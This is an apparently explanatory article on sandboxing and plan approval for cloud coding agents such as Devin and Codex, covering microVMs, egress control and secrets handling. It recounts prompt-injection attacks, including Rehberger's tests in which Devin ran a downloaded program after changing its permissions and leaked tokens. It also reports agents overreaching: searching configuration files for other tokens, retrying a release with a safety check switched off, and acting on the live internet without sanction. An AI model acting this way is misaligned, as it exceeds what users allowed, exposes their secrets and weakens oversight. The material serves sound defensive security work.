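# Sandboxed cloud execution and plan approval for autonomous coding agents

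## Why a coding agent is given its own computer

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside software called a harness. The model proposes a command, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next command. The harness also enforces permissions and keeps the session history. Many people run such an agent on their own laptop, where it can do nearly anything they could do by typing. Devin (from Cognition), OpenAI's Codex in the cloud, Anthropic's Claude Code on the web and Google's Jules work on a remote computer instead. The agent gets a command line, a copy of the project's files and sometimes a browser, and it returns a set of changes at the end. Some of these products also present a plan first and wait for a person to accept, change or reject it, a step called plan approval.

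The remote computer is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs, networks and credentials the code inside can reach. Following a small task from start to finish helps show why an agent needs one.

### One failing test

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first outputs a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it and returns the results, which list three failures. The model then requests the faulty source file and its tests, and the harness returns their contents. On the third pass, the model edits the source file and has the harness rerun the tests, and all three pass. The model's fourth output only reports the fix, and the loop ends because the output contains no command to execute.

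The model only produces text. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness extracts the requested command from that text, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. A short job might take about three commands. Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of commands.

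By the end of even this small task, the computer has run code that no person in the session has read. The first test run executed the project's tests and the libraries they load, and the last executed a change the model had just written. The agent needs the result of each run to choose its next step, so if someone stopped to read all the code before each run, the reading would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. The volume of code also makes this impractical. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents.

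NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's AI Red Team (its in-house attackers) issued in January 2026, treats arbitrary code execution as inherent to the design of coding agents. If that is right, inspection cannot be the main safeguard, and much depends on where the code runs.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

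The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages other programs' access to the hardware. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own files and its own view of the network, but it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and boots its own operating system, including the kernel. Docker's *What is a container?* says that virtual machines provide stronger isolation, although containers are Docker's own product. Code in a container calls the host's kernel directly, so a flaw in that kernel can give the code control of the entire host. Code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through a boundary that the hardware enforces.

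The stronger boundary used to require much more memory and a slower start. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to reduce both. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the one Amazon built for its cloud, which begins running an application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. That overhead is low enough for a provider to run a separate kernel for every task.

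Three more terms concern what passes in and out of the sandbox. Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandbox may contact, often through an allowlist of permitted domains. A secret is a password, token or key that gives access to another system. A pull request, as described in GitHub's *About pull requests*, is a proposal to merge code changes from one line of development into another, which people can discuss and review first. A cloud agent's work usually leaves the sandbox as a pull request.

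### Mistakes, planted instructions and overreach

An agent can do damage even when nobody intends harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, sorts dangerous actions by cause. The first cause relevant here is a mistake about what an action will affect. For example, the agent might treat a shared database as a test copy, or somebody else's branch as its own.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a project file, and the agent treats that text as instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer.

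Overreach is harder to recognise because each step looks like ordinary problem-solving. The agent understands the task but goes beyond what the user allowed in order to finish it. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. In another, a safety check stopped a software release and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Some incidents are close to plain mistakes. When a user wrote "cancel my job", the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Anthropic lists a further cause, a model pursuing its own goal, but wrote that it did not see this in practice. A sandbox designer can treat that case as overreach, since the sandbox would have to stop the same actions.

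In a larger case in July 2026, which Willison summarised on his blog, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. In the worst instance, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's open-source project, apparently because it mistook the project for part of the exercise. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. The agents reached the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately given them open access. It had also turned off the developers' own safety filters. The setup lacked egress control. An allowlist covering only the exercise's own machines would have kept the agents from reaching the project.

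Such a barrier works regardless of why the agent tried to cross it. This is the best argument for giving the agent its own computer, which also lets people run the loop without approving every command. In *Designing agentic loops*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed three options for running an agent unattended: use a secure sandbox, use someone else's computer, or take the risk, which he thought most people did. He preferred someone else's computer. The worst outcomes he could see there were that an attacker steals the code copied onto the machine, or that bad code reaches the project attached to it. Both are real losses that a separate machine does not prevent by itself.

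### The lethal trifecta

An agent is exposed to data theft when it combines three capabilities that Willison (2025) identified in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Such an agent can read instructions planted by an outsider, collect the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

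The underlying weakness is that a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same sequence of text. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. He was scornful of products that promise to detect 95% of such attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through. His examples include a connector for GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, that supplied all three capabilities. It could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, open private projects, and create pull requests that leaked the private material.

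A coding agent can hardly do without the first two. It needs the source code, which is often private, and it reads libraries, documentation and bug reports that strangers wrote. The natural one to remove is therefore the third, a way to send data out, and Willison observed that vendors usually fixed the flaws he had collected by blocking it. The GitHub case shows that a network connection is only one way out. The rule also covers only theft, so an agent with no outside connection can still delete every file it can write to.

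Models have become much harder to trick since Willison wrote this. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running in auto mode, a setting in which a second model vets actions in place of the user. Later that summer, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on the same setting that by his count worked 80% of the time. Willison noted, after a reader corrected him, that the agent in that attack never obeyed a planted instruction. It ran hostile code from a downloaded archive while doing what looked like normal work. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does little to prevent this. A sandbox with restricted egress and no valuable secrets inside, which Rehberger recommended, limits what the hostile code can do.

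### What NVIDIA's Red Team requires

NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance lists controls for these concerns, three of them mandatory. The first, egress control, blocks connections to arbitrary sites so that hostile code cannot send data out or open a channel through which an attacker operates the machine directly. The second prevents the agent from writing files outside its workspace, the folder that holds the project. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for example whenever someone opens a command line, so an agent that can alter one of them can make code run later, outside the sandbox.

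The third control protects the agent's own configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace. These files can contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, often outside the sandbox. They can also contain standing instructions that shape the agent's behaviour in every later session. A malicious hook in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA's rule is that only a person may change these files, by editing them by hand, and that the agent may not change them even with the user's approval.

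The further recommendations deal with what remains:

- Stop the agent from reading files outside the workspace, apart from the few it needs.
- Put the whole development environment in the sandbox, hooks and helper programs included, since many products confine only the command line.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel, through a virtual machine or microVM.
- Supply only the secrets that the task at hand requires, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens.
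- Destroy and rebuild the sandbox regularly, so that old code and credentials do not pile up in it.
- Ask for approval afresh each time an action would breach the isolation, and never store the answer.

The last item shows that NVIDIA wants to keep human approval but not rely on it. People who must approve every action begin to click without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Willison reports that in one Anthropic study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Even an attentive reviewer would face a technical problem, because the harness can show a command before it starts but cannot see or control what other programs do once the command launches them. Approving "run the tests" therefore in effect approves everything the tests do. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce limits on every process in the sandbox, however it started. The user would then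 be asked for approval only rarely, in cases nobody foresaw, and some actions would stay forbidden even if the user approved them.

In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, the same team reported on six months of attacking agents. Where a company had restricted egress properly, the attackers had to work through the agent's own conversation, which was slower and less reliable. They could still often get the agent to reveal secrets in the chat window, because the secrets were in its environment. So restricting egress does not remove the need to keep secrets where the agent can't find them. The report gives no counts, and most of the agents it covers were chat assistants connected to company systems, so it is better evidence about which controls matter than about how often cloud coding agents fail.

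Much of the January guidance has a developer's own laptop in mind, and a disposable remote machine meets part of it from the outset. There is no home folder full of personal keys to read, and nothing accumulates if the provider discards the machine after each task. The network, the secrets that somebody copies in, and the configuration files inside the project still need separate decisions. Ordinary bugs in the agent's code fall outside the guidance altogether, since NVIDIA leaves inaccurate output to the user, and no sandbox will catch them. How exposed the users of a given cloud agent are depends largely on five questions:

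1. What separates the agent's machine from other machines, a shared kernel or a hardware boundary?
2. Which outside addresses can it contact, and at what stage of the work?
3. Which secrets does it hold, and what would each of them open?
4. What does a person approve, and does that happen before the agent acts or afterwards?
5. What leaves the sandbox, and who examines it before it takes effect?

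## Devin: a virtual machine for every session

Devin is a coding agent from the company Cognition. Its language model and the loop around it, which Cognition calls the brain, always run in Cognition's cloud. Its commands run on a separate virtual machine called the Devbox, which has a command line, a browser and a code editor. According to Cognition's *Enterprise Deployment*, the Devbox opens an encrypted connection to Cognition's cloud when it starts, and all later instructions and results travel over that connection.

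Hostile code on the Devbox therefore runs on a different computer from the brain, the software that decides what to run next. The drawback is that parts of the project have to leave the Devbox. Cognition notes that even when the Devbox runs inside a customer's own network, the brain processes snippets of context in Cognition's cloud.

### From a bug report to a sleeping machine

If a customer reports that a login page rejects valid passwords, a developer can hand the report to Devin in the web app or in Slack (a workplace chat program). An automation can also start a session as soon as the report arrives. In May, Pesok (2026) reported in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* that events, schedules and other Devin sessions had begun to start more sessions than people working interactively did. As a result, nobody is watching when many sessions begin.

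The Devbox boots from a snapshot, a saved disk that holds the project and the libraries it needs. Cognition builds the snapshot from a short configuration file called a blueprint. Devin then reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a pull request, though the user can ask to review a plan first. Next, Devin offers to test the change. If the user accepts, it starts the application, clicks through the login page and returns a screen recording with notes on what passed and failed. The machine has had a full Linux desktop since February 2026 (Cognition, *Introducing Devin 2.2*, 2026), so Devin can test desktop programs as well as websites.

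Pesok, who works on this testing at Cognition, writes that early versions tested unrelated features or got lost in the setup. Devin now has to write a test plan based on the source code before it starts testing. It also misreports its results less often if it has to write down the expected outcome just before each action.

After that, the pull request usually has to wait for the project's automated checks, which run on other servers and may take an hour, and for a human reviewer, who may take a day or two. According to Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026), Devin's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, saves the Devbox's memory, running processes and files, and then shuts the machine down. When a test result or review comment arrives, the hypervisor restores all of it and the session continues from the same point.

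Review comments are also text from outside, and on a public project almost anyone can write them. A sleeping agent that wakes to read them is therefore open to prompt injection long after its user has moved on. Cognition's release notes list a setting that lets administrators reduce this risk by allowing comments into a session only from people who have access to that session.

### Why Cognition rejected containers

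Running the agent in a container would be simpler, and Cognition expects most companies that build their own cloud agent to start that way. Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that these companies will run into trouble with security and long tasks.

The security problem with containers is that they share the host's kernel. Code that breaks through it can reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container on the host. If a provider runs many customers on the same hardware, one session could expose other companies' data.

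Many projects also need their own containers, such as a Docker container that runs a database or background service. *Blockdiff* (Alberti, 2025) gives this as a reason for choosing virtual machines, because running Docker inside Docker causes well-known difficulties. In a virtual machine, Docker runs much as it would on a developer's own computer. Alberti wrote the first version of otterlink, Cognition's hypervisor.

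Cognition says containers offer no reliable way to save a session's full state, stop paying for the computer and resume later. A containerized agent has to keep running while it waits for a review, and a crash or timeout during that wait loses the session. Cognition concedes that this hardly matters for short, self-contained jobs such as updating a library, where the agent can finish in one pass and exit.

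These posts are partly sales material. Cognition concludes in them that most companies should buy a cloud agent rather than build one, and says its own microVMs took more than a year of hypervisor engineering. One post suggests that any compromised container exposes all its neighbours, but the attacker would first need a way to escape the container. Still, engineers outside Cognition make much the same case for separate kernels.

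### What an attacker would have to break

*From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026) compares the main options. Bhardwaj works on agent infrastructure at OpenAI, a competitor. He starts with the system call, a program's request for the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send data over the network.

Programs in a container send their system calls directly to the host's kernel. The operator can limit the container's memory and processor time and block risky calls. But an agent may need almost any tool, so the operator can't predict which calls it will make, and a strict filter will sometimes break legitimate work.

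gVisor, an open-source system, puts a substitute in between. A program called the Sentry reimplements much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary process and handles the agent's system calls itself, while a helper called the Gofer deals with files. Someone who exploits a bug in the Sentry gains control of a restricted process and not of the host. To go further, the attacker needs another exploit against the real kernel, through the few requests the Sentry may make.

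An attacker who controls the kernel inside a microVM must still break out to reach the host. They could do this through KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, or through the software that emulates disks and network cards for the microVM. Bhardwaj points out that QEMU, an older and much larger emulator, has a history of exploitable bugs in its emulated devices. Newer emulators support fewer devices and use Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They can also confine each device separately, so that an attacker who breaks the disk software does not gain access to the network.

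| Isolation | What an attacker must break to control the host | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, through any system call the container may make | Strict filters can block tools the agent needs |
| gVisor | The Sentry or Gofer, and then the host's kernel through a restricted interface | Some agents turn out to need a complete Linux machine |
| MicroVM | KVM or the imitation devices, plus any restrictions placed around those devices | Slower switching between guest and host, and harder sharing of memory and graphics processors |

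Bhardwaj recommends starting with microVMs because engineers can often fix a slow system later but cannot undo a breach. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, also regards containers as weaker than microVMs, but he thinks the ranking of other shared-kernel tools, such as the one built into macOS, depends on which attacks are considered. Both men are independent of Cognition, but they have built microVM systems and so are not neutral about the technology. They also argue from how the systems are built and do not count how often anyone has broken out of each.

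On this evidence, Cognition chose the stronger kind of isolation, but it overstates the protection when it writes that there is "no path" from one session to another's files and credentials. Bhardwaj says escapes from virtual machines remain possible, and he expects AI models to get better at finding and combining the bugs an escape requires.

### Saving a disk in a fifth of a second

Putting a machine to sleep after every step is only practical if saving it is quick. Alberti reports that a disk snapshot usually took 30 minutes or more when Cognition rented its virtual machines from Amazon's EC2 service. With otterlink it takes a few seconds. Much of the improvement comes from blockdiff, a program Cognition has released as open source, which saves only the parts of a disk that have changed.

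The process depends on how the host stores virtual disks:

1. Each virtual disk is one large file on the host. For a new session, the host makes a copy-on-write copy of a base disk, which holds the operating system. At first both files point to the same physical storage, so there is almost nothing to copy. Alberti timed an ordinary copy of a 128 GB disk at 24.5 seconds and a copy-on-write copy at 0.008 seconds.
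2. The session changes something. Say the base disk has three blocks containing A, B and C, and the session replaces B with B2. The host stores B2 in a new place. The base disk still contains A, B and C, while the session's disk contains A, B2 and C and shares two of its blocks with the base. Real blocks are typically 4 KB each.
3. To take a snapshot, blockdiff requests the extent map of both files from the file system. An extent is a run of neighbouring blocks, and the map gives its position in the file and its physical location on the drive.
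4. Blockdiff compares the maps. Wherever both files point to the same physical location, the contents must be identical, so it leaves those blocks out. In the example only the block with B2 remains.
5. It writes a snapshot file with a short list of the changed ranges, followed by their data. Even this data needs no copying, because the snapshot can point to the storage that the session's disk already uses.
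6. To restore the disk, blockdiff takes the base and puts the changed ranges back in their places.

Blockdiff is fast because it never reads the contents of the disk. Creating a 20 GB snapshot takes about 200 milliseconds on Cognition's machines, while just reading or writing that much data takes about 6.5 seconds. Skipping the contents can't cause Blockdiff to miss a change, but it can cause it to save slightly more than necessary, for example if a program overwrites a block with the same contents and the host stores the new version somewhere else.

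The 200 milliseconds cover only the local step. Cognition then uploads the snapshot at about 2 GB per second, so 20 GB takes about ten more seconds. Bhardwaj warns that a system that reports success before the upload finishes does not yet have a copy that would survive if the host failed.

The savings in storage are also large. Suppose 100 customers each use the same 15 GB operating system and add 1 GB of their own software. Full copies would take 100 × (15 + 1) = 1,600 GB. With one shared base and 100 sets of differences, the total is 15 + 100 × 1 = 115 GB, about a fourteenth as much. If each customer also has one sleeping session with another 50 MB of changes, that adds only 5 GB in total. Alberti cares more about the time this saves than the space, because a machine can wake much sooner if the host has to fetch 50 MB instead of several gigabytes.

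Snapshots can also build on one another, so a user can roll the disk back to an earlier point in the session. Cognition's first attempt at this ran inside the virtual machine and covered only the user's home folder, so it could not undo installing a program. Snapshots taken from outside the machine cover the whole disk. Rollback still can't undo effects elsewhere, such as a message Devin has sent or a record it deleted from a company's database.

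In 2025 Alberti listed efficient snapshots of memory as an unsolved problem. By April 2026 Cognition was saving memory along with the disk across thousands of simultaneous sessions, though it has described the method only in outline. Saving memory creates a security risk, because an intruder's program that is running when the machine goes to sleep will be running again when the machine wakes. NVIDIA's advice to rebuild sandboxes regularly is meant to remove such programs.

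### Rehberger's tests in 2025

In April 2025 Johann Rehberger paid $500 for a month of Devin and tried to make it act against its user. That August he described its vulnerabilities in a series on flaws in AI tools. Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that by mid-August the series had covered ten products or product groups, including Codex, Claude Code and Jules.

In Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger describes planting text in a GitHub bug report and on a website he controlled. He then gave Devin an ordinary task, to look into the bug report. Devin followed the report's link to the website, downloaded a program and tried to run it. When the operating system blocked it, Devin changed the file's permissions and ran it anyway, which gave Rehberger remote control of the Devbox. Devin often stopped the program soon afterwards, but Rehberger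 found that secrets could leak within milliseconds, too fast for a person watching the session to intervene.

Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes tests that extracted a user's stored secrets from Devin's machine, including access tokens for Slack and the project tracker Jira. At the time, Devin made these secrets available as environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read. The same attacks also exposed private source code and any other file on the machine. In a further test, described in Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger used a built-in tool that publishes part of the Devbox on the internet so that users can try out a website. Devin published the machine's files with this tool without needing anyone's approval.

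The routes out differed in where the connection began, and so in what would have stopped them:

| Route out | Where the connection begins | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, or Devin's browser | The Devbox | An allowlist of outside addresses |
| An image from another site in Devin's chat window | The user's own browser | Refusing to load images from unknown sites |
| A link that Devin posts in Slack | Slack's preview feature, or whoever clicks the link | Disabled previews, which worked, but a click still sent the data |
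| A published part of the Devbox | Outside, through an address Cognition provides | A person's approval before publication |

Devin had unrestricted internet access by default, so the most important missing defence was egress control. As the table shows, egress control alone would not have been enough, because a firewall around the Devbox has no effect on an image that loads in the user's browser. Rehberger found only one defence working as intended, the disabled Slack previews.

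Rehberger showed what was possible with Devin in April 2025 but gave no success rates. Devin refused some of his requests until he presented them differently, and newer models would probably refuse more. But he was able to extract data because Devin had access to secrets and open routes for sending them out, and neither condition depends on the model.

None of these attacks required breaking out of the virtual machine, because the secrets were already on the Devbox. Rehberger reported no access to the host or to another customer's session. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between a sandbox and its host, which protects the host, from the boundary between the sandbox and the rest of the network, which protects the data inside the sandbox. A microVM strengthens only the boundary with the host, so secrets can still leak when that isolation holds.

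Rehberger reported the flaws to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company had a page inviting such reports, Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), and it acknowledged his within a few days. He then asked several times about fixes and dates. After more than 120 days without an answer, he published. His recommendations to Cognition were:

- Block outgoing connections by default, and let customers open the ones they need.
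- Ask the user to approve sensitive actions through a separate channel, and don't rely on the model's judgment or a confirmation in the chat.
- Don't load images or show links from untrusted sites in the chat window.
- Warn customers that an attacker can obtain any secret on a Devbox, and that they should not connect one to a company's private network.
- Watch for prompt injection when Devin visits unknown sites or downloads programs, and tell customers to install security software on the machine.

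He advised users to monitor Devin and to keep sensitive data and important systems away from it. This is safe, but it rules out much of the work companies buy Devin to do. Cognition offers private connections into customers' networks because Devin could not otherwise reach the code and services it is supposed to work on.

### What Cognition has changed since

Cognition does not appear to have replied to Rehberger publicly. Its product has changed in ways that match several of his recommendations, though he may not be the reason.

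Cognition's *Security profiles* describes reusable sets of restrictions that administrators can now use to limit network access. A profile can contain an allowlist of addresses, and on machines that Cognition runs, the system blocks every other outgoing connection, whether it comes from a command, the browser or an installer. If Devin needs an unlisted address, it asks, and a person can add the address for that session. A mandatory profile sets a limit that these approvals can't exceed. The limit also applies to any sessions that Devin starts, so Devin can't get around the rules by delegating the work.

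If an allowlist includes GitHub, data can still leave through GitHub. Profiles can therefore also make Devin's access to code repositories read-only and remove the token that lets it use GitHub's other features directly.

Profiles are optional. Without one, the network stays open, as it was when Rehberger tested it, whereas OpenAI's Codex starts with the network closed. Cognition's deployment guide still strongly recommends internet access for the Devbox. The less strict kind of profile, which Cognition calls "recommended", lets people with the right permission opt out. A company that wants the protection has to make the profile mandatory, and Cognition suggests doing so only after a trial period, once the list covers what the company's teams need.

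Cognition has changed how Devin handles secrets. In an older help page, it told users that their applications could read a stored secret like any other environment variable. It also suggested saving a project's secrets on the machine before taking a snapshot, which put them into every session started from that snapshot. Under Cognition's current rules, Devin supplies a secret only to the commands that need it, and a project's secrets never become part of a snapshot.

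A hostile program that lists its environment variables should now find much less. But Devin still decides which commands need a secret, and a planted instruction could trick it into giving one to the wrong command. Users can require their approval each time Devin uses a secret, which would give them a chance to stop such a leak, but this setting is off by default. Approving hundreds of uses a day could also lead to the approval fatigue that NVIDIA warns about, so the setting seems best for the few secrets that could do serious harm if leaked.

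The image problem took longest to address. On 11 November 2026, 19 months after Rehberger's report, Cognition added an option that loads images from other sites only after the user clicks on them, according to its release notes (Cognition, 2026). Again, an administrator has to switch it on.

The way Cognition builds snapshots leaves one security gap. Installing a project's libraries often requires more internet access than the agent later needs, so administrators can give these builds a looser network policy or none at all, even if the profile for sessions is mandatory. Project secrets are also available during the build. A malicious library could therefore send secrets out over an open connection before Devin has done anything, and if it stayed on the disk, every later session would start with it. A build policy that allows only the necessary package sites would reduce the risk.

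### Outposts: the customer's own machines

Since July 2026, customers have been able to run Devin's commands on a machine they choose instead of the Devbox. Cognition's *Introducing Devin Outposts* (2026) announced the service, which keeps the brain in Cognition's cloud. The machine might be a server with graphics processors, a virtual machine inside a private network or a Mac mini. Devin can then investigate a failed training run on the server where it failed, query a test database that can be reached only from the company's network, or build an iPhone app, which requires a Mac.

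An outpost is a named queue. The customer installs a small program from Cognition, called a worker, on the machine. The worker connects to Cognition's cloud and monitors the queue. When someone starts a session, one worker claims it, runs its commands and edits files locally, and returns to the queue when the session ends. All connections start from the customer's side, so the customer does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic.

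The customer also becomes responsible for isolating sessions. In the simplest setup, every session runs on the same long-lived machine, and anything one session leaves behind may still be there for the next. Everyone who shares the outpost can run commands on that machine. A safer arrangement creates a new virtual machine or container for each session and deletes it afterwards. Cognition publishes software that does this on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, and companies such as Namespace sell the same arrangement as a service.

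Cognition still controls which repositories and connected tools an outpost session may use, but it does not install firewall rules on a customer's machine. It passes on the network allowlist, which the customer has to enforce. If nobody has set that up, a profile marked mandatory restricts nothing on the network, and approving or refusing Devin's request for an address does not change what the machine can reach. Devin then runs inside the company's network with whatever access that machine has, which is the situation Rehberger warned about.

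Cognition recommends Outposts mainly for small, trusted teams and for companies with long experience running remote development machines. It directs customers with strict security needs to a dedicated installation that Cognition operates and that connects privately to the customer's network.

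## OpenAI Codex in the cloud: the network is closed before the agent starts

In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the network is closed by default, whereas Devin's stays open until an administrator restricts it. Because a project's libraries have to come from the internet, and fetching private ones takes a password or token, Codex installs everything first. It then removes the secrets, closes the network and starts the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this a two-phase runtime model. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent falls between the two defaults, starting with a recommended allowlist.

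OpenAI launched a new version of the service in September 2026. OpenAI's description of the two phases predates that launch, and the new version may handle secrets and the network differently. *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's page on internet access, was current that month and still described the agent as offline by default.

OpenAI says it runs each task in a container it manages, separate from the user's computer and from unrelated data. Readers can't tell from the word "container" how strong the isolation is, because a provider can run a container inside a microVM. The cloud company Vercel does so in its Sandbox service, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*.

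### A private package, step by step

Suppose an online shop's code depends on a private library that calculates invoices. The company keeps the library in a registry, a server from which developers download packages, and the registry requires a token. The company sets up a Codex environment, which is a saved configuration for the project, and stores the token in it as a secret. A developer then asks Codex to fix a rounding error in the invoices. Following the order in OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, this happens next:

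1. Codex creates a container and copies in the project's code, at the branch or version the developer chose.
2. Codex decrypts the token and runs the company's set-up script with internet access. The script uses the token to download the invoice library, and it also installs the public packages that the shop needs.
3. Codex removes the token and applies the environment's internet setting, which is off unless the company has changed it.
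4. The agent starts. It finds the error, edits the code and runs the tests. They work offline because the library is already on the disk.
5. Codex shows the developer its answer and a diff, a line-by-line list of what changed. The developer can open a pull request or ask for more work.

Suppose the documentation inside one of the public packages contains a planted instruction to collect passwords and send them to a stranger. The agent may read the instruction in step 4 and even obey it. It would find no registry token and have no connection to send anything over, but it could still read all the source code, including the private library.

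The table compares the phases on the three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The last column shows what changes if the company lets the agent use the internet.

| | Set-up | Agent, network off | Agent, network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Open | Closed | Open to the sites the company allows |
| Registry token | Present | Removed | Removed |
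| Source code | Present | Present | Present |
| Untrusted text | Arrives with the packages, but no model reads it | The model may read it in project files and packages | The model may also read it on websites |
| Missing part of the trifecta | A model exposed to untrusted content | A way to send data out | None |

Removing the token and closing the network are separate protections. If the company later opens the network, an attacker who tricks the agent could get the source code but not the token. Rehberger's tests of Devin succeeded because the machine had secrets and outbound network access, and by default the Codex agent has neither.

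Even with the network off, data can leave the container in the diff. An agent following a planted instruction could copy private text into its changes, or write code that sends data out when somebody runs it elsewhere. The developer who reviews the diff has to catch this. Changes to the project's list of packages need particular care, because if the developer accepts one, the next set-up will install whatever the list names, with the network open and the token present.

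### What set-up can leak or leave behind

Set-up is the vulnerable phase, as it is in Devin's snapshot builds. Many package managers run a package's code while installing it, so a malicious package could send out the token and the source code before the agent starts, without having to trick a model.

Restricting network access during set-up would help here too, because a malicious package would have fewer places to send data. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, set-up scripts have full access to the internet. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar sequence for its own sandboxes, but its example allows access only to GitHub and the npm package registry during installation, then blocks all access. The company can also limit the damage from a stolen token by issuing one that can only download the packages the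 project needs.

Whether Codex fully removes a secret also depends on how the customer stores and uses it. Codex offers ordinary environment variables as well as secrets, but the variables stay available for the whole task, so a company that enters its token as a variable gives it to the agent. A script can also expose a token by writing it into a configuration file. Codex removes the secret it supplied, but OpenAI does not describe any search for copies on the disk. A safer script uses the token for the download without saving it.

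Any such copy could outlast the task, because Codex caches the container for up to 12 hours so later tasks start faster. To build the cache, it checks out the project's default branch, runs the set-up script and saves the result. A later task starts from the saved state and switches to its own branch.

That branch may need newer packages than the cache contains, and an offline agent could not fetch them. The customer can therefore add a maintenance script, which updates the packages whenever Codex resumes a cached container. OpenAI lists this script as running before the internet setting takes effect. If the branch came from an outside contributor, that person's package list may determine what the script installs while the network is still open, so someone should check the list before starting a task.

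For Business and Enterprise customers, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache. If one developer's set-up leaves a token or a malicious package on the disk, colleagues' tasks can start with it too. The agent's work should not spread this way, because Codex saves the cache after set-up and before the agent begins. Codex discards the cache automatically if someone changes the scripts, environment variables or secrets. A user can also reset it by hand, which affects everyone who shares the environment.

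In the new version, Codex does more of the set-up itself. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), Codex inspects the project, works out which tools and package versions it needs, and prepares and tests the environment. A person reviews the resulting report and files and then publishes the environment, and each task starts from it in a separate workspace. This saves people from writing scripts, but it also means a model reads project files during set-up. If the model also has access to the network and the secrets at that point, all three parts of the trifecta are present. The review could catch a bad configuration, but it would come too late to stop a leak during set-up.

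### What the agent can't do offline

An offline agent can't look up documentation online, so it relies on the model's training and the files in the container. The training may predate the library version the project uses. Customers can reduce this problem by having the set-up script download the documentation along with the packages.

If the agent finds halfway through a task that it needs another library, it can't install one. The developer has to add the library to the set-up script, which makes Codex discard the cache and build a new one.

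Some tests can't run offline. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wanted to run tests that call the live service of Alpaca, a stock brokerage. The agent could simulate the service, but the tests would then miss any difference between the simulation and the real service. Tests against a live service also often need a key, and Codex removes secrets before the agent runs. The customer could supply the key as an ordinary environment variable, but the agent would then have both a usable key and a connection.

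OpenAI first let customers open the agent's network in June 2025. McKay wrote in *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* that developers had been asking for it. The uses he listed were installing dependencies, running tests without manual set-up, and reaching staging servers, which are test copies of a live system. When the setting later disappeared from some accounts, one user in the forum thread *Codex missing internet access controls* called Codex "pretty useless" without it. Such posts help explain why a customer would open the network, but there are too few to show how many do.

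For Codex on a user's own computer, OpenAI offers a partial substitute. By default, its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live pages, so the agent can look things up without contacting a site that an attacker controls. The index may still contain planted instructions, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

The cloud service has since gained more connections. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that Codex can now test an application in a browser or on a desktop inside its cloud environment. Customers can give it temporary credentials through OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity, and connect it to private databases through the networking service Tailscale.

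These features make live testing possible, but they bring back some of the risks that the two-phase design removes. A temporary credential is still a secret that a hostile program might use or copy, although a stolen copy soon stops working. A connection to a private database increases the amount of data the agent could leak, so the customer has more reason to restrict where that data can go.

### The settings for opening the network

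Customers set internet access separately for each environment, so one project can be online while others stay offline. When access is on, OpenAI lets them limit it in two ways.

The first is an allowlist of domains. The customer can start with an empty list and add sites, start with a preset called "Common dependencies" that covers popular sources of packages and code, or allow every site.

The second limits the HTTP methods a request may use. GET retrieves a page or file, HEAD retrieves only information about it, and OPTIONS checks which methods a server accepts. A customer can allow these three and block the rest, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs use to submit, change or delete data. The restriction also blocks some legitimate work, such as a test that places a trial order with an outside service.

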